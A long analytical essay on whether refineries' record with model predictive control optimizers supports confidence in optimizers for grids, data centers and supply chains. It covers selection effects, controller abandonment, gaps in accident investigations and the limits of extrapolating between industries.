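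The accident record doesn't justify crediting the controller for the quieter 95%. MPC is normally of little use during a startup, because its model describes the unit only around ordinary operating conditions. An optimizer would therefore be absent from most startup accidents whether it was harmless or dangerous, so its absence doesn't show which it is.

An optimizer could still affect these accidents by changing how often a unit has to restart. As a rough model:

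accidents per year = risk in steady operation + restarts per year × risk per restart

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 per year of steady operation and one in 5,000 per restart. With two restarts a year, the overall rate is one accident in 2,000 years. If steadier control prevents one of those restarts, the rate falls to about one in 3,300 years. If running closer to the limits causes one more emergency shutdown a year, and so one more restart, the rate rises to about one in 1,400 years. The risk in steady operation is the same in all three cases. In the third case, investigators of a startup accident would find that the controller was switched off, even though its use had made the accident more likely.

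Slow damage can have the same effect. The Tesoro refinery relied on the Nelson curves, published by API, which give the temperatures and hydrogen pressures that different steels can withstand. Hot hydrogen damages steel slowly during ordinary running, and the weakened metal may then fail during a startup. An optimizer that held a unit close to such a limit for years could shorten the life of the steel and still be off on the day it failed. No evidence shows that this happened at Tesoro, but because it could happen, investigators would need to know how a unit had run in the months before an accident and how close it was to its limits when the upset began, as well as whether the controller was on at the time.

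### Has an advanced controller contributed to an accident?

Published investigations that name MPC as a contributor to a refinery accident are hard to find. The US Environmental Protection Agency investigated one accident connected to control equipment, an explosion in a hydrocracker, which breaks down heavy oil with hydrogen at high pressure. According to edie's *Refinery accident caused by lack of management, report finds*, the agency's list of causes included poor attention to human factors in the design and operation of temperature monitoring and control. Operators also failed to follow the emergency procedure for depressurizing and shutting down the reactor. The case is evidence about how people and instruments worked together in an emergency, and it does not show an optimizer pushing a unit past its limits.

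The lack of a clear case is modest evidence against the most direct kind of failure, in which MPC drives a steadily running unit into disaster. If this had happened often, at least one major investigation would probably have identified it, even though many smaller accidents never receive a major investigation.

An indirect contribution from the controller would be much easier to miss. To find it, investigators would have to reconstruct which limits the controller was using, who had changed them and how close to those limits it had kept the unit. Even much simpler records can be missing. At Toledo, the radar gauge on the vessel that overflowed was working on the day of the accident, but the refinery's data archive had not stored its readings for 13 months.

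## What is missing from the record?

The unstored gauge readings at Toledo left a gap in one investigation. The refinery record as a whole has larger gaps, which do more harm because they are not random. A selection effect is a bias that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a record or stay in it. In the refinery record, it can arise from the choice of units for MPC, the way vendors counted installations, operators switching controllers off, and the choice of accidents to investigate. Most of these biases make optimizers look safer than they are.

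### Which units received controllers

Because an MPC project pays for itself mainly through higher output, refiners had most reason to start with large, busy units. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) puts the average cost of a project on a crude distillation unit at more than several hundred thousand dollars. Before the controller starts, the project team repairs valves, calibrates instruments and retunes the basic loops, which can prevent upsets by itself. The article cites studies in which 40–80% of a plant's basic loops had room for significant improvement. If upsets become rarer after an MPC project, this preparatory work may account for part of the decline.

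Sites that use MPC well also train people differently. Saudi Aramco maintains more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, and Forbes and colleagues report clearly better use of them where operators take basic MPC training and communicate well with engineers. Such sites probably handle alarms and maintenance better too. If we compared refineries that use MPC heavily with those that use it little, we would therefore attribute some of the effects of good management to the software and overestimate how safe optimizers are.

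Comparing units within a refinery could produce the opposite error. Catalytic crackers were among the earliest units to get MPC, and they are dangerous whatever controls them, as the explosions at Torrance and Superior showed. A cracker with an optimizer would have a worse accident record than a water-treatment unit without one because its contents are more hazardous.

Comparing a unit with its own past avoids both problems, but only for a while. Forbes and colleagues point out that the "before" figures are often no longer valid a few years after installation because the process has changed. A fair comparison might last two or three years, which is far too short to measure how often rare accidents happen.

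### What vendors counted

The survey total of more than 4,600 applications depends on what each vendor counted as a single application. Forbes and colleagues write that engineers can put a whole process under one large controller or divide it among several small ones, which are easier to understand and can be switched off separately. The same unit might therefore add one application to the total or five, depending on how its control was designed.

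Replacement projects could inflate the total further. According to Oil & Gas Journal, owners often start a new project within five years that closely resembles the original. A vendor that recorded both would count two applications on one unit. But a survey of vendors can easily miss controllers that refiners built themselves, which would lower the total.

For the reassuring argument, the useful quantity is how long controllers actually ran. If no accident happens in N controller-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N a year. (At that rate, the chance of seeing no accidents would be e⁻³, or about 5%.) Suppose that 2,000 controllers each ran for ten years without causing an accident. That makes 20,000 controller-years, and the true rate is unlikely to be above one accident in about 6,700 controller-years. Now suppose that owners switched off 1,300 of the controllers after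 two years:

1,300 × 2 + 700 × 10 = 9,600 controller-years

The limit is now one in 3,200. The number of installations is the same, but the evidence is only about half as strong.

### Where the 65% figure comes from

The 1,300 in that example is 65% of 2,000. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) claims that, among owners who do not regularly maintain their models, about 65% of projects end up switched off in the second and third years. It cites a 2006 article, a 2018 private communication and a 2008 report by ARC Advisory Group, a consulting firm.

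The 2006 source is the same Oil & Gas Journal article, by David Shook, and it is probably where the number began. Shook divided MPC applications into four groups:

| Share of applications | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months of starting |
| 40% | Inadequate support, no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good support, no monitoring | Keep delivering benefits, but smaller ones |
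| 10% | Adequate support and online monitoring | Deliver increasing benefits |

The top two rows add up to 65%. If this is the origin of the claim, it changed as it was repeated. A quarter of Shook's applications failed within months, well before the second year. His shares add up to 100%, so they seem to describe all applications, including the well-maintained ones. "Fail" could also cover a controller that is still on but earns nothing. Shook names no study behind the four percentages, so the 65% is best read as an informed estimate. He also had a commercial interest in a high number, because he was chief technical officer of Matrikon, a control-software company, and was arguing for the kind of monitoring that such companies sell.

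The same article also cites a Shell survey, which found that the company's advanced controllers were on 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants, which found 77%. Those averages are hard to reconcile with two-thirds of all controllers failing, unless they exclude controllers that owners had already abandoned or come from companies with unusually good maintenance. In a Japanese survey cited by Forbes and colleagues, 33% of MPC users called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. Deterioration is evidently common, but nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many controllers are abandoned because of it.

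In *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira describe how controllers fall out of use, from an owner's side. They worked for Braskem, a Brazilian chemical company, and supported controllers from several vendors on 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. Once the project team had left, controllers without proper maintenance tended to lose their benefits. Instruments developed faults, new product recipes made models outdated, and staff who understood the system moved on. Operators who found a controller switched off and did not know why were reluctant to turn it back on. Sometimes nobody had reported that the fault was fixed, so a controller could stay off after the reason for switching it off had gone. The paper gives no failure rates, and polymer lines change products more often than most refinery units, so it is better evidence of how controllers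 fall out of use than of how often they do.

### What the survivors look like

Suppose refiners install 100 controllers and 10 are troublesome. Operators switch off eight of those 10 within the first year. An engineer who later studies the 92 still running finds two troublesome ones, or about 2%, although 10% were troublesome at installation.

The effect on upsets depends on how much worse the troublesome controllers are. In this version, each troublesome controller causes 0.2 upsets a year and each sound one causes 0.01.

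| | All 100, as installed | The 92 still running |
|---|---|---|
| Troublesome controllers | 10 | 2 |
| Expected upsets a year | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Upsets per 100 controllers a year | 2.9 | 1.4 |

An estimate of a new controller's risk based only on the surviving controllers would be about half the true figure. Published reports on newer AI systems may have the same bias if abandoned trials are less likely to be written up.

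The example assumes that operators are good at identifying troublesome controllers. If they switched off eight at random, about 10% of those left running would still be troublesome and there would be no bias. Real operators are probably somewhere in between. They tend to switch off controllers they do not understand, which would remove some that are dangerous and some that are better than they appear.

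Operators also notice some faults more easily than others. A controller that makes abrupt moves annoys them every day, but one that relies on a slowly drifting sensor may run smoothly and give them no reason to intervene while it uses up the unit's margin. A controller's survival for years is therefore fairly strong evidence that it does not behave roughly, but much weaker evidence that it does not erode margin, the danger at issue in the warning argument.

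Switching MPC off was also a safeguard, and in the example it prevented 1.6 upsets a year. The basic loops normally keep running without MPC, and the operator adjusts their setpoints by hand. The refinery record therefore covers optimizers that people could override, on units that could run without them. If switching off a new system is equally practical, 2 in 92 is a reasonable forecast once the early failures are gone. If its operators cannot switch it off, or would not dare to, 10 in 100 is a better forecast.

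### Switched on, but doing little

Some controllers drop out of use without being switched off. Companies usually track MPC by its service factor, the share of time a controller is on. In Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, the consultant Allan Kern warns that controllers commonly stay on while their performance is badly degraded. Kern has a reason to stress the weaknesses of the models MPC uses, because he invented a rival method that works without them. But Shook also says that operators commonly narrow a controller's limits, as they did on the catalytic cracker that Boder described.

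A controller with ten inputs might be on for 95% of the year even though operators have narrowed the permitted range of eight inputs so far that those inputs can hardly move. Its service factor would still be 95%, but the optimizer would have only two inputs to work with. A year without an accident on that unit would be weak evidence that optimizing close to limits is safe, because the optimizer could do so little. Counting such years in full makes the reassuring argument look stronger than it is.

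Kern suggests measuring how much a controller moves its inputs and how often operators have to step in. He writes that most large users have improvised their own measures, but that no industry standard has emerged. This seriously hinders any study of the past, because even a refiner willing to share its service factors might be unable to say how much its controllers were doing.

### Which accidents are investigated

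The published counts of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events leave out most near misses. The American Petroleum Institute's standard has a further tier for warning signs, such as excursions beyond safe operating limits and demands on shutdown systems. Counts of these would give the earliest evidence that safety margins were shrinking, but companies generally don't publish them.

A fire at Chevron's refinery in El Segundo, California, on October 2, 2025, shows how such a warning can go unseen. The refinery processes 285,000 barrels a day and supplies 40% of southern California's jet fuel, according to Reuters' *Major Fire Shuts Units at Chevron's El Segundo Refinery* (2025), which reported no injuries. In a three-page summary of its own investigation, Chevron traces the fire to a pipe between a furnace and a distillation column. Sulfur compounds had corroded the pipe at a spot where nobody measured its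 thickness. Twice before the fire, inspectors had taken readings about three feet away that met the company's definition of a threat to the equipment, but nobody wrote the recommendation that should have followed. If the pipe had held, outsiders would probably never have learned of those readings.

According to the summary, operators began an emergency shutdown within 45 seconds, which is somewhat encouraging about the shutdown equipment. There is no mention of an optimizing controller. An optimizer on a furnace may have reason to raise the temperature, which generally speeds up this type of corrosion. Chevron's team reviewed the furnace's operating data, but the summary doesn't include the temperatures or how the refinery chose them. Although nothing suggests that a controller contributed to the fire, the published information is not enough to rule it out.

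An outside investigator might have pressed further, partly because of the refinery's history. In 2013, federal and state investigators examined a pipe sample from El Segundo's crude unit and found that corrosion of the same general kind had removed up to 60% of the wall, according to the CSB. Chevron's summary does not mention that finding.

The CSB apparently never opened an investigation of the 2025 fire. Steenstra, O'Brien and Batterman, in *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*, attribute the reported decision to a federal government shutdown and a lack of funds. In a plan dated the day before the fire, the CSB (2025) expected to furlough 40 of its 44 employees. But money may not have been the only reason, because on October 27 the agency opened a case on a fatal explosion at an explosives plant in Tennessee that happened eight days after the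 El Segundo fire. CSB's *Current Investigations* listed seven open cases in September 2026, none of them at an oil refinery.

Even in normal years, the agency investigates few events. Steenstra and colleagues count 102 in-depth investigations since 1998, or about four a year across all industries. Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025) cites 586 reports of accidental releases over five years, or about 117 a year. At those rates, roughly one in 30 reported releases gets a full investigation.

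The CSB has begun to publish short accounts of other releases. The four volumes so far cover 26, 25, 30 and 13 incidents, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board issues new set of chemical release reports*. These accounts rely heavily on the companies. In the latest volume, CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026), the agency bases its finding about a 2021 explosion at Phillips 66's Los Angeles refinery on the company's own investigation. The account appeared almost five years after the explosion.

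How much the public learns about a refinery accident can depend on the county where it happens, because local governments sometimes report more than the CSB does. After a fire at the Martinez refinery in California in February 2025, the county health department commissioned JEM Advisors' *Independent Incident Investigation/Root Cause Analysis of the Martinez Refining Company LLC* (2025). That report is 51 pages long and includes comments from a public hearing, while the CSB's volume covers the same fire in two pages.

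Choosing cases by deaths and damage probably hides an optimizer's mistakes more than its successes. The worst accidents tend to happen when MPC is off, and outside investigators seldom examine minor upsets during steady running, when it is on. Some successes are also missing, because there is nothing to investigate when good control prevents an upset.

The future of federal investigations is also uncertain. The White House proposed closing the CSB in fiscal 2026, but Congress kept its budget at about $14 million, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that the White House again proposed no money for fiscal 2027, while House Republicans proposed a cut of more than 40%. At that time, only two of the agency's five board seats were filled. A stopgap law then extended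 current federal spending through December 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had yet to pass an extension, and that without one federal funding would lapse for the third time that year.

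## When does evidence from one industry carry over to another?

Even a complete and unbiased record would cover only refineries. To apply it to a power grid or a warehouse, we need a reason to think that what held in refineries will also hold there.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's test for analogies, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the known case, and no critical difference may break that connection in the new case. Counting similarities is not enough. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, but this list does not separate the features that life depends on from those that make no difference to it.

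The encyclopedia illustrates this with geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the analogy, a mathematician checks whether each assumption in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, not how closely boxes resemble rectangles overall.

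The reassuring argument rests on optimizers having run refinery units near their limits without a visible wave of disasters, but it does not establish why there was none. If separate shutdown systems kept refineries safe, a new system needs those too, and if operators did it by switching off troublesome controllers, a new system needs operators who can do the same. A power grid could resemble a refinery in most respects and still lack the feature that kept refineries safe.

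### Safeguards in name only

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes the claim that something works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Her main example is a nutrition program in Tamil Nadu, India, which taught mothers how to feed young children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other local nutrition programs with half to three-quarters of the decline. Bangladesh then adopted a program modeled on it. After six years, mothers in the program areas had learned some of the lessons, but malnutrition was as common there as in areas without the program.

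Teaching mothers could improve children's diets only where mothers controlled the food. In Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and in households shared with a mother-in-law, she was in charge of the women's work. Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Cartwright separates mothers' lack of control from a lack of support factors, the other things a cause needs to produce its effect, since the project did supply food along with the lessons. The program reached mothers in both places, but mothers in Bangladesh had less control over food.

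The word "operator" could mislead in the same way. In a refinery, it means someone who can turn MPC off and keep the unit running on its basic control loops. A new system may also have an operator, but if that person cannot run it without the software, they do not provide the safeguard that a refinery operator does.

Engineers use "proven in use" arguments to justify using a component elsewhere on the basis of its past service. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions for such an argument. The environments must be similar, and so must the components, so much so that a component normally counts as a different one after a bug fix. Users must also record every failure and all the time in service. These conditions would be hard to meet with the refinery record, even for a controller moving to another refinery, because nobody has a full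 count of how long the installed controllers ran.

Schäbe and Braband's example of a changed environment is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 because of software reused from Ariane 4. The older rocket flew 116 times in all, and none of its three losses came from this component. Ariane 4's engineers had left three variables without error handling because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large margin of error. Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration removed the margin that had existed on the old flight path, and the computers on both the main and back-up platforms crashed.

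The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine involved in at least six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. By one rough estimate, it had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour of operation, that would be only a sixth of the 300,000 failure-free hours required for the lowest safety rating. One of the faults appeared only when someone typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. This fault had been in the software from the start, but years of treatments had not revealed it.

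### Re-weighting the refinery record

When two settings differ only in how common certain conditions are, a simple calculation can correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the doctors can estimate its average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

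For accidents, the corresponding rule is that the risk in the new setting equals the risk within each condition, weighted by how common that condition is there:

R* = Σ R(z) · P*(z)

Here z is a condition, such as having an independent shutdown system, and R(z) is the accident rate under that condition in the original setting. P*(z) is the share of sites in the new setting that meet it, and the sum runs over all the conditions.

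In an invented example, a dangerous demand arises at each site once every ten years on average, and an independent shutdown fails one time in 100. At a site without a shutdown, every demand causes an accident.

| | Accidents per site per year | Share of refineries | Share of new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shutdown | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 95% | 30% |
| No independent shutdown | 0.1 | 5% | 70% |
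| Weighted average | | about 0.006 | about 0.07 |

With the same optimizer and the same demands, the new sites would have about 12 times as many accidents as the refineries, so applying the refinery average to them would underestimate their accidents.

Almost all of the 0.07 comes from sites without a shutdown system, and refineries provide the least evidence about these. A study covering 1,000 refinery site-years would include only 50 without a shutdown system. On average, five accidents would occur in those 50, but chance could easily produce anything from two to nine. If every refinery had a shutdown system, there would be no data for that row.

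The calculation assumes that the risk within each condition is the same in both settings. Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) describes three levels at which two populations can differ, and re-weighting corrects only for the first, the mix of conditions. The second is the strength of a cause. If demands arose once a year at the new sites instead of once in ten years, the true figure would be 0.7, and re-weighting would not reveal it. The third is the mechanism itself. In Khosrowi's example, extra teaching helps pupils in one school but could hurt them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Similarly, an additional alarm might help in a quiet control room but make things worse in one already flooded with alarms, as Toledo's was.

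Re-weighting also goes wrong when the recorded condition is only a proxy for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which tends to correlate with age but has no influence on the treatment. If New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, adjusting for skill introduces an error. "Has a shutdown system" could also be a proxy. In another industry, 95% of sites might report having one, as in refineries, but half of those systems might share a sensor with the controller and fail along with it. The formula would then give 0.006 accidents a year, while the true rate would be about 0.053.

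A harder problem arises when the optimizer changes the condition. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease and is altered by the treatment. Margin lies similarly between an optimizer and an accident. Suppose a site with wide margins has 0.001 accidents a year and a site with narrow margins has 0.01. If 80% of the new sites have wide margins today, the formula gives an average of 0.0028. But if installing the optimizer reduces that share to 20%, the average becomes 0.0082, almost three times as high. The weights must therefore describe the sites as they will be once the optimizer is running, which a survey done before installation cannot measure.

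*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains a related requirement for software testers, who must generate each test case with the probability it will have in real operation. An optimizer that moves a system toward its limits changes those probabilities too.

### Checking a mechanism before using it

Before re-weighting, an analyst has to establish that the risks within each condition are alike in both settings. Measuring them in the new setting would show this directly, but it would also make the refinery evidence unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. He proposes comparing only the stages of the causal chain where important differences are likely to show up. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews this proposal in detail.

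Steel's example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold. They caused cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, another major cause. Researchers compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could learn this without deliberately exposing anyone.

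When an optimizer moves a setpoint closer to a limit, a disturbance may exceed the smaller margin and require the shutdown system to act, and that system then works or fails. Demands on the shutdown system come late in this chain, so they would be good to compare between a trial site and a similar refinery. If the trial site had no more demands than the refinery, many earlier differences would probably not matter. That inference is sound only if every route to an accident passes through the stage being compared. Slow corrosion can weaken a pipe without ever triggering a shutdown, so investigators would have to compare it separately. Steel's method also has a second limit, which is that it establishes whether a cause operates in the new setting but does not establish how large its effect will be.

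Khosrowi adds that when nobody has tried the cause in the new setting, ordinary operating data contain no traces of its effect. Researchers could look for such traces with aflatoxins because people had already eaten them. His example of an untried cause is a plan to give out bed nets against malaria. If a region has never had bed nets, nobody can tell from its health statistics whether people will hang them over beds or fish with them. Similarly, if a grid has never run an optimizer, years of its operating data will be little help in predicting how an optimizer would use up the grid's margin.

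Parts of the chain can still be tested. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide on the nets, and ask residents what they would do with a free net. Engineers of a new system could trip its shutdown on purpose and count the failures, or time operators' responses to a simulated alarm. They could also feed the optimizer a false sensor reading in simulation and see how much its output changed. None of this requires giving the optimizer control of the live system. It would be much harder to test in advance how far people will let the margin shrink over several years once the savings have become part of the budget.

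### What each argument requires

The reassuring argument is about the accident rate, which is how often dangerous situations arise multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail when one does. To apply the argument to a new system, its supporters must show that the system has the safeguards that kept this rate low in refineries, or equally good replacements. They cannot safely leave out any major safeguard, because the refinery record does not show how much each one contributed.

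The warning argument requires less similarity between the two industries. The new system must also be pushed toward its limits, and its safeguards must be weaker. If the shutdown is needed 0.1 times a year and fails one time in five, the accident rate is 0.02 a year, or 20 times that of a refinery with a good shutdown. If the push were half as strong and demands fell to 0.05 a year, the rate would still be ten times as high.

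A difference between refineries and other infrastructure can strengthen the warning from the refinery record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, an argument that Mars might have simple life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Because cold hinders life, the Antarctic evidence supports life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago more strongly than life on present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. Similarly, shutdown systems help prevent accidents, so evidence that optimizers push refineries toward their limits is more worrying for infrastructure without such systems, even though that infrastructure is less like a refinery.

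Work on nuclear precedents supports the same conclusion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and concludes that a cautionary lesson requires less similarity between the two technologies than copying a policy does. One such lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, an early US proposal for international control of nuclear technology. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. That lesson could apply to a technology quite unlike a bomb, as long as rival states still resist being kept in second place. A cautionary lesson still requires some similarity, because it fails if the one mechanism it relies on is missing.

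The two arguments may also need different levels of support. An analogy can make a conclusion probable, or it can merely show that an idea deserves investigation. The weaker kind of support is enough when someone uses the warning to ask a grid operator to measure its margins. Using the refinery record to justify leaving out a safeguard requires the stronger kind, and so does using the warning to justify a ban. Cartwright points out that people can err by adopting programs that will fail or by rejecting ones that would have worked. If the reassuring argument does not carry over, that alone does not show that the new system is dangerous.

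The warning has a weak point of its own, because the push toward limits has support factors too. Refiners could run close to their limits because their models were good enough to keep variation small. A poorly modeled system, with larger swings and so a larger σ, should keep a wider margin. Whether it does depends on whether its engineers know how large the swings are. With an upper limit of 100 and the same reserve of 1.96 standard deviations as before:

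| True σ | σ the engineers assume | Setpoint | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98.0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 98.0 | about 26% |

The poorly modeled system in the second row is no more likely to cross its limit than the well-modeled one in the first, because its owner gives up some profit to run it further from the limit. The risk rises only in the third row, where the engineers believe their model is three times as precise as it is.

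Operators would soon correct an error that large in their estimate of everyday variation, because they would see the measurement cross its limit about a quarter of the time. But an error about rare disturbances can last for years, because ordinary operation doesn't reveal it. Ariane 4's engineers could be wrong about their margin of error without finding out, as long as the rocket kept to its usual flight path. The warning is therefore most convincing for systems that run smoothly day to day and whose worst disturbances are unfamiliar. Both arguments are weaker where operators know their model is poor and leave room for error, because such a system lacks the precision that let refiners run close to their limits, as well as one of the things that may have kept refineries safe.

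## Are refineries better modelled and slower than AI-managed systems?

Refinery controllers mostly did not have the advantage over newer systems that is often claimed for them, a model built from physics and chemistry. They are also often said to have had more time to act, which is right when the comparison is with a power grid, but much less so with data-center cooling or a supply chain.

### What a refinery controller's model contains

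The model in a typical refinery MPC contains only coefficients from step tests, and the same arithmetic would work for a furnace, a column or a paper machine. A first-principles model instead starts from laws such as the conservation of mass and energy. Qin and Badgwell explain that first-principles models are hard to justify economically because process units differ so much from one another. A refiner would have to pay for a new model for almost every unit, while an aircraft maker can spread the cost of one model over hundreds of identical aircraft.

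Their survey counted 93 applications of nonlinear MPC out of more than 4,600 in total, or about 2%. Even fewer used first principles, because some of the nonlinear products relied on neural networks or other curves fitted to data.

First-principles models are used elsewhere in a refinery. Designers size columns and furnaces with models based on mass and energy balances and on how each component divides between liquid and vapor. The unit optimizer, in the layer above MPC, often uses a similar steady-state model. Such a model can usefully predict how the unit will behave in conditions it has never been in, which a fitted model can't do reliably. However, a steady-state model gives only the point where the unit will settle, while MPC's fitted model predicts how the unit will move on the way there.

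A fitted model can be badly wrong and still work, because the controller keeps measuring the result and correcting it. Suppose a controller wants to raise a furnace's temperature by 8 degrees. Its model predicts 4 degrees for each extra 1% of fuel, but the true figure is 6. If the controller waits for the furnace to settle after each move, this happens:

| Move | Change in fuel | Change in temperature | Result |
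|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +12 | 4 degrees too hot |
| 2 | −1% | −6 | 2 degrees too cold |
| 3 | +0.5% | +3 | 1 degree too hot |

The general rule is:

new error = old error × (1 − true response / modeled response)

The error shrinks as long as the true response is in the predicted direction and less than twice the predicted size. Real controllers make smaller moves and don't wait for the unit to settle, but they rely on the same kind of correction.

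The table also shows the effects of a poor model. The furnace spent some time 4 degrees above its target, which is harmless only if the process could tolerate the extra heat, and it took three settling periods to come within a degree of the target. A crude model is therefore good enough when there is time for several corrections before anything breaks.

Refiners' real advantage was that they had tested the same unit the controller would run, and they had time to do this for most units. They also had workarounds for cases where a single fitted model was not enough. In one of the first MPC applications, a power plant's steam generator responded faster at high load than at low load, so Richalet's group varied the interval between the controller's calculations.

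### Grids, cooling and supply chains

Grid engineers have better physics than refiners do. If losses are negligible, the power flowing along a transmission line is:

P = (V₁·V₂ / X)·sin δ

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and δ is the angle by which the voltage wave at one end leads the wave at the other. Engineers can use equations of this kind to calculate the flows on thousands of lines, including after an outage that has never happened.

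The uncertainty comes from the equipment people connect to the lines. Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose settings determine what the plant does when the voltage dips. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., found that inverters often disconnected during minor disturbances because of their settings. In 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines to keep them connected.

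Demand now poses a similar problem. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, explain that grid planners have implicitly assumed that most demand stays connected after a fault. That was reasonable for homes, shops and factories, which are scattered and use varied equipment, but it is much less reasonable for a cluster of data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) and react to the same voltage dip in similar ways.

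Data-center cooling is closer to a refinery unit. Heat passes from the servers to air or liquid and then outdoors, and engineers can measure the effect of a change in fan speed much as they would in a step test. The time available after a failure depends on how much heat the system can absorb:

rate of warming = heat not removed / heat capacity

If cooling fails in a hall with 1 MW of servers and all the heat goes into 2,000 cubic meters of air, the air warms by 10°C in about 24 seconds. If pumps can still circulate 50 cubic meters of chilled water to absorb the heat, the same warming takes about 35 minutes. An optimizer that saved money by keeping less chilled water in reserve would therefore leave less time to respond, even if the hall's temperature before a failure stayed the same.

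The computing load can change much faster than its cooling can. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) describes loads that can change their demand by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. AI training is a particular concern because, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), it runs large clusters of processors in close synchrony, so their power use rises and falls together.

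A model of a data center can also go out of date quickly. A refinery catalyst often ages over months, but an owner can switch a data center from cloud services to AI training without changing the building.

Logistics has no equivalent of the power-flow equations, and fitted models are less reliable there because people and firms react to the controller. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units of a drug and two hospitals each order the 60 they need. The software gives each of them 50. Next month both hospitals order 72, expecting to receive five-sixths of their order again. The software records a rise in demand from 120 to 144 and buys more, although patients are using no more of the drug. Once supplies recover, the hospitals use up their surplus and order fewer than 60.

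A model fitted to earlier orders would miss both changes, and fitting it more closely to those orders would not help. But these errors usually develop over days or weeks, so someone has time to phone the hospitals and ask what they need.

### The data-center events behind NERC's alert

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about "computational loads" such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It was the third alert at that level. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), it issued the alert because such loads had disconnected unexpectedly many times in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and planning studies had not predicted the losses.

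NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes one of these events. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area with many data centers. PJM places the event in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia-based utility. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then reconnected it several times, as designed, in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, but no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

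About 1,500 MW of data-center load left the grid during a series of voltage dips. When the voltage dips, a data center's batteries take over, and in many designs the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also count the dips and, after a set number (typically three within a minute), stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand. In this event, the first three dips came within about 16 seconds and lasted 166 milliseconds in total. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

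The line's protection worked as designed, and the data centers' counters worked as their owners had set them. Most of the loss came from repeated reconnection combined with counting. Planners with perfect power-flow equations would still have missed it unless they also knew about the counters.

An ordinary step test might also have missed the counter. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, none of them mandatory. One is to test new sites before regular operation, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10% with the computers running. This is much like a refinery step test and should produce a better model than documents alone. But a 10% change is far smaller than the dips of July 2024, and a single dip would not trigger a counter set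 to three. Another action, collecting each site's protection settings, is more likely to reveal the counter.

There have been other similar disconnections. By May 2025, CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of power engineers, had listed a second loss of about 1,500 MW in Dominion's area, one of similar size in Texas, and three events in Ireland, the largest of them 321 MW. PJM dates the second Dominion event to February 17, 2025.

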